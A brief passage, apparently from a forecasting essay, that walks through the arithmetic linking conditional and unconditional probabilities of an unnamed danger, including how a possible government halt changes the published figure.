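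Readers can check the figures against one another. The 45% and 15% average to the present 30%, as they should if the indicator is as likely to appear as not. The unconditional 25% is 80% of 30% plus 20% of 5%. This holds only if governments are no more likely to impose a halt when the danger is high. A forecaster who expects governments to notice real danger should publish a lower unconditional figure and explain why.
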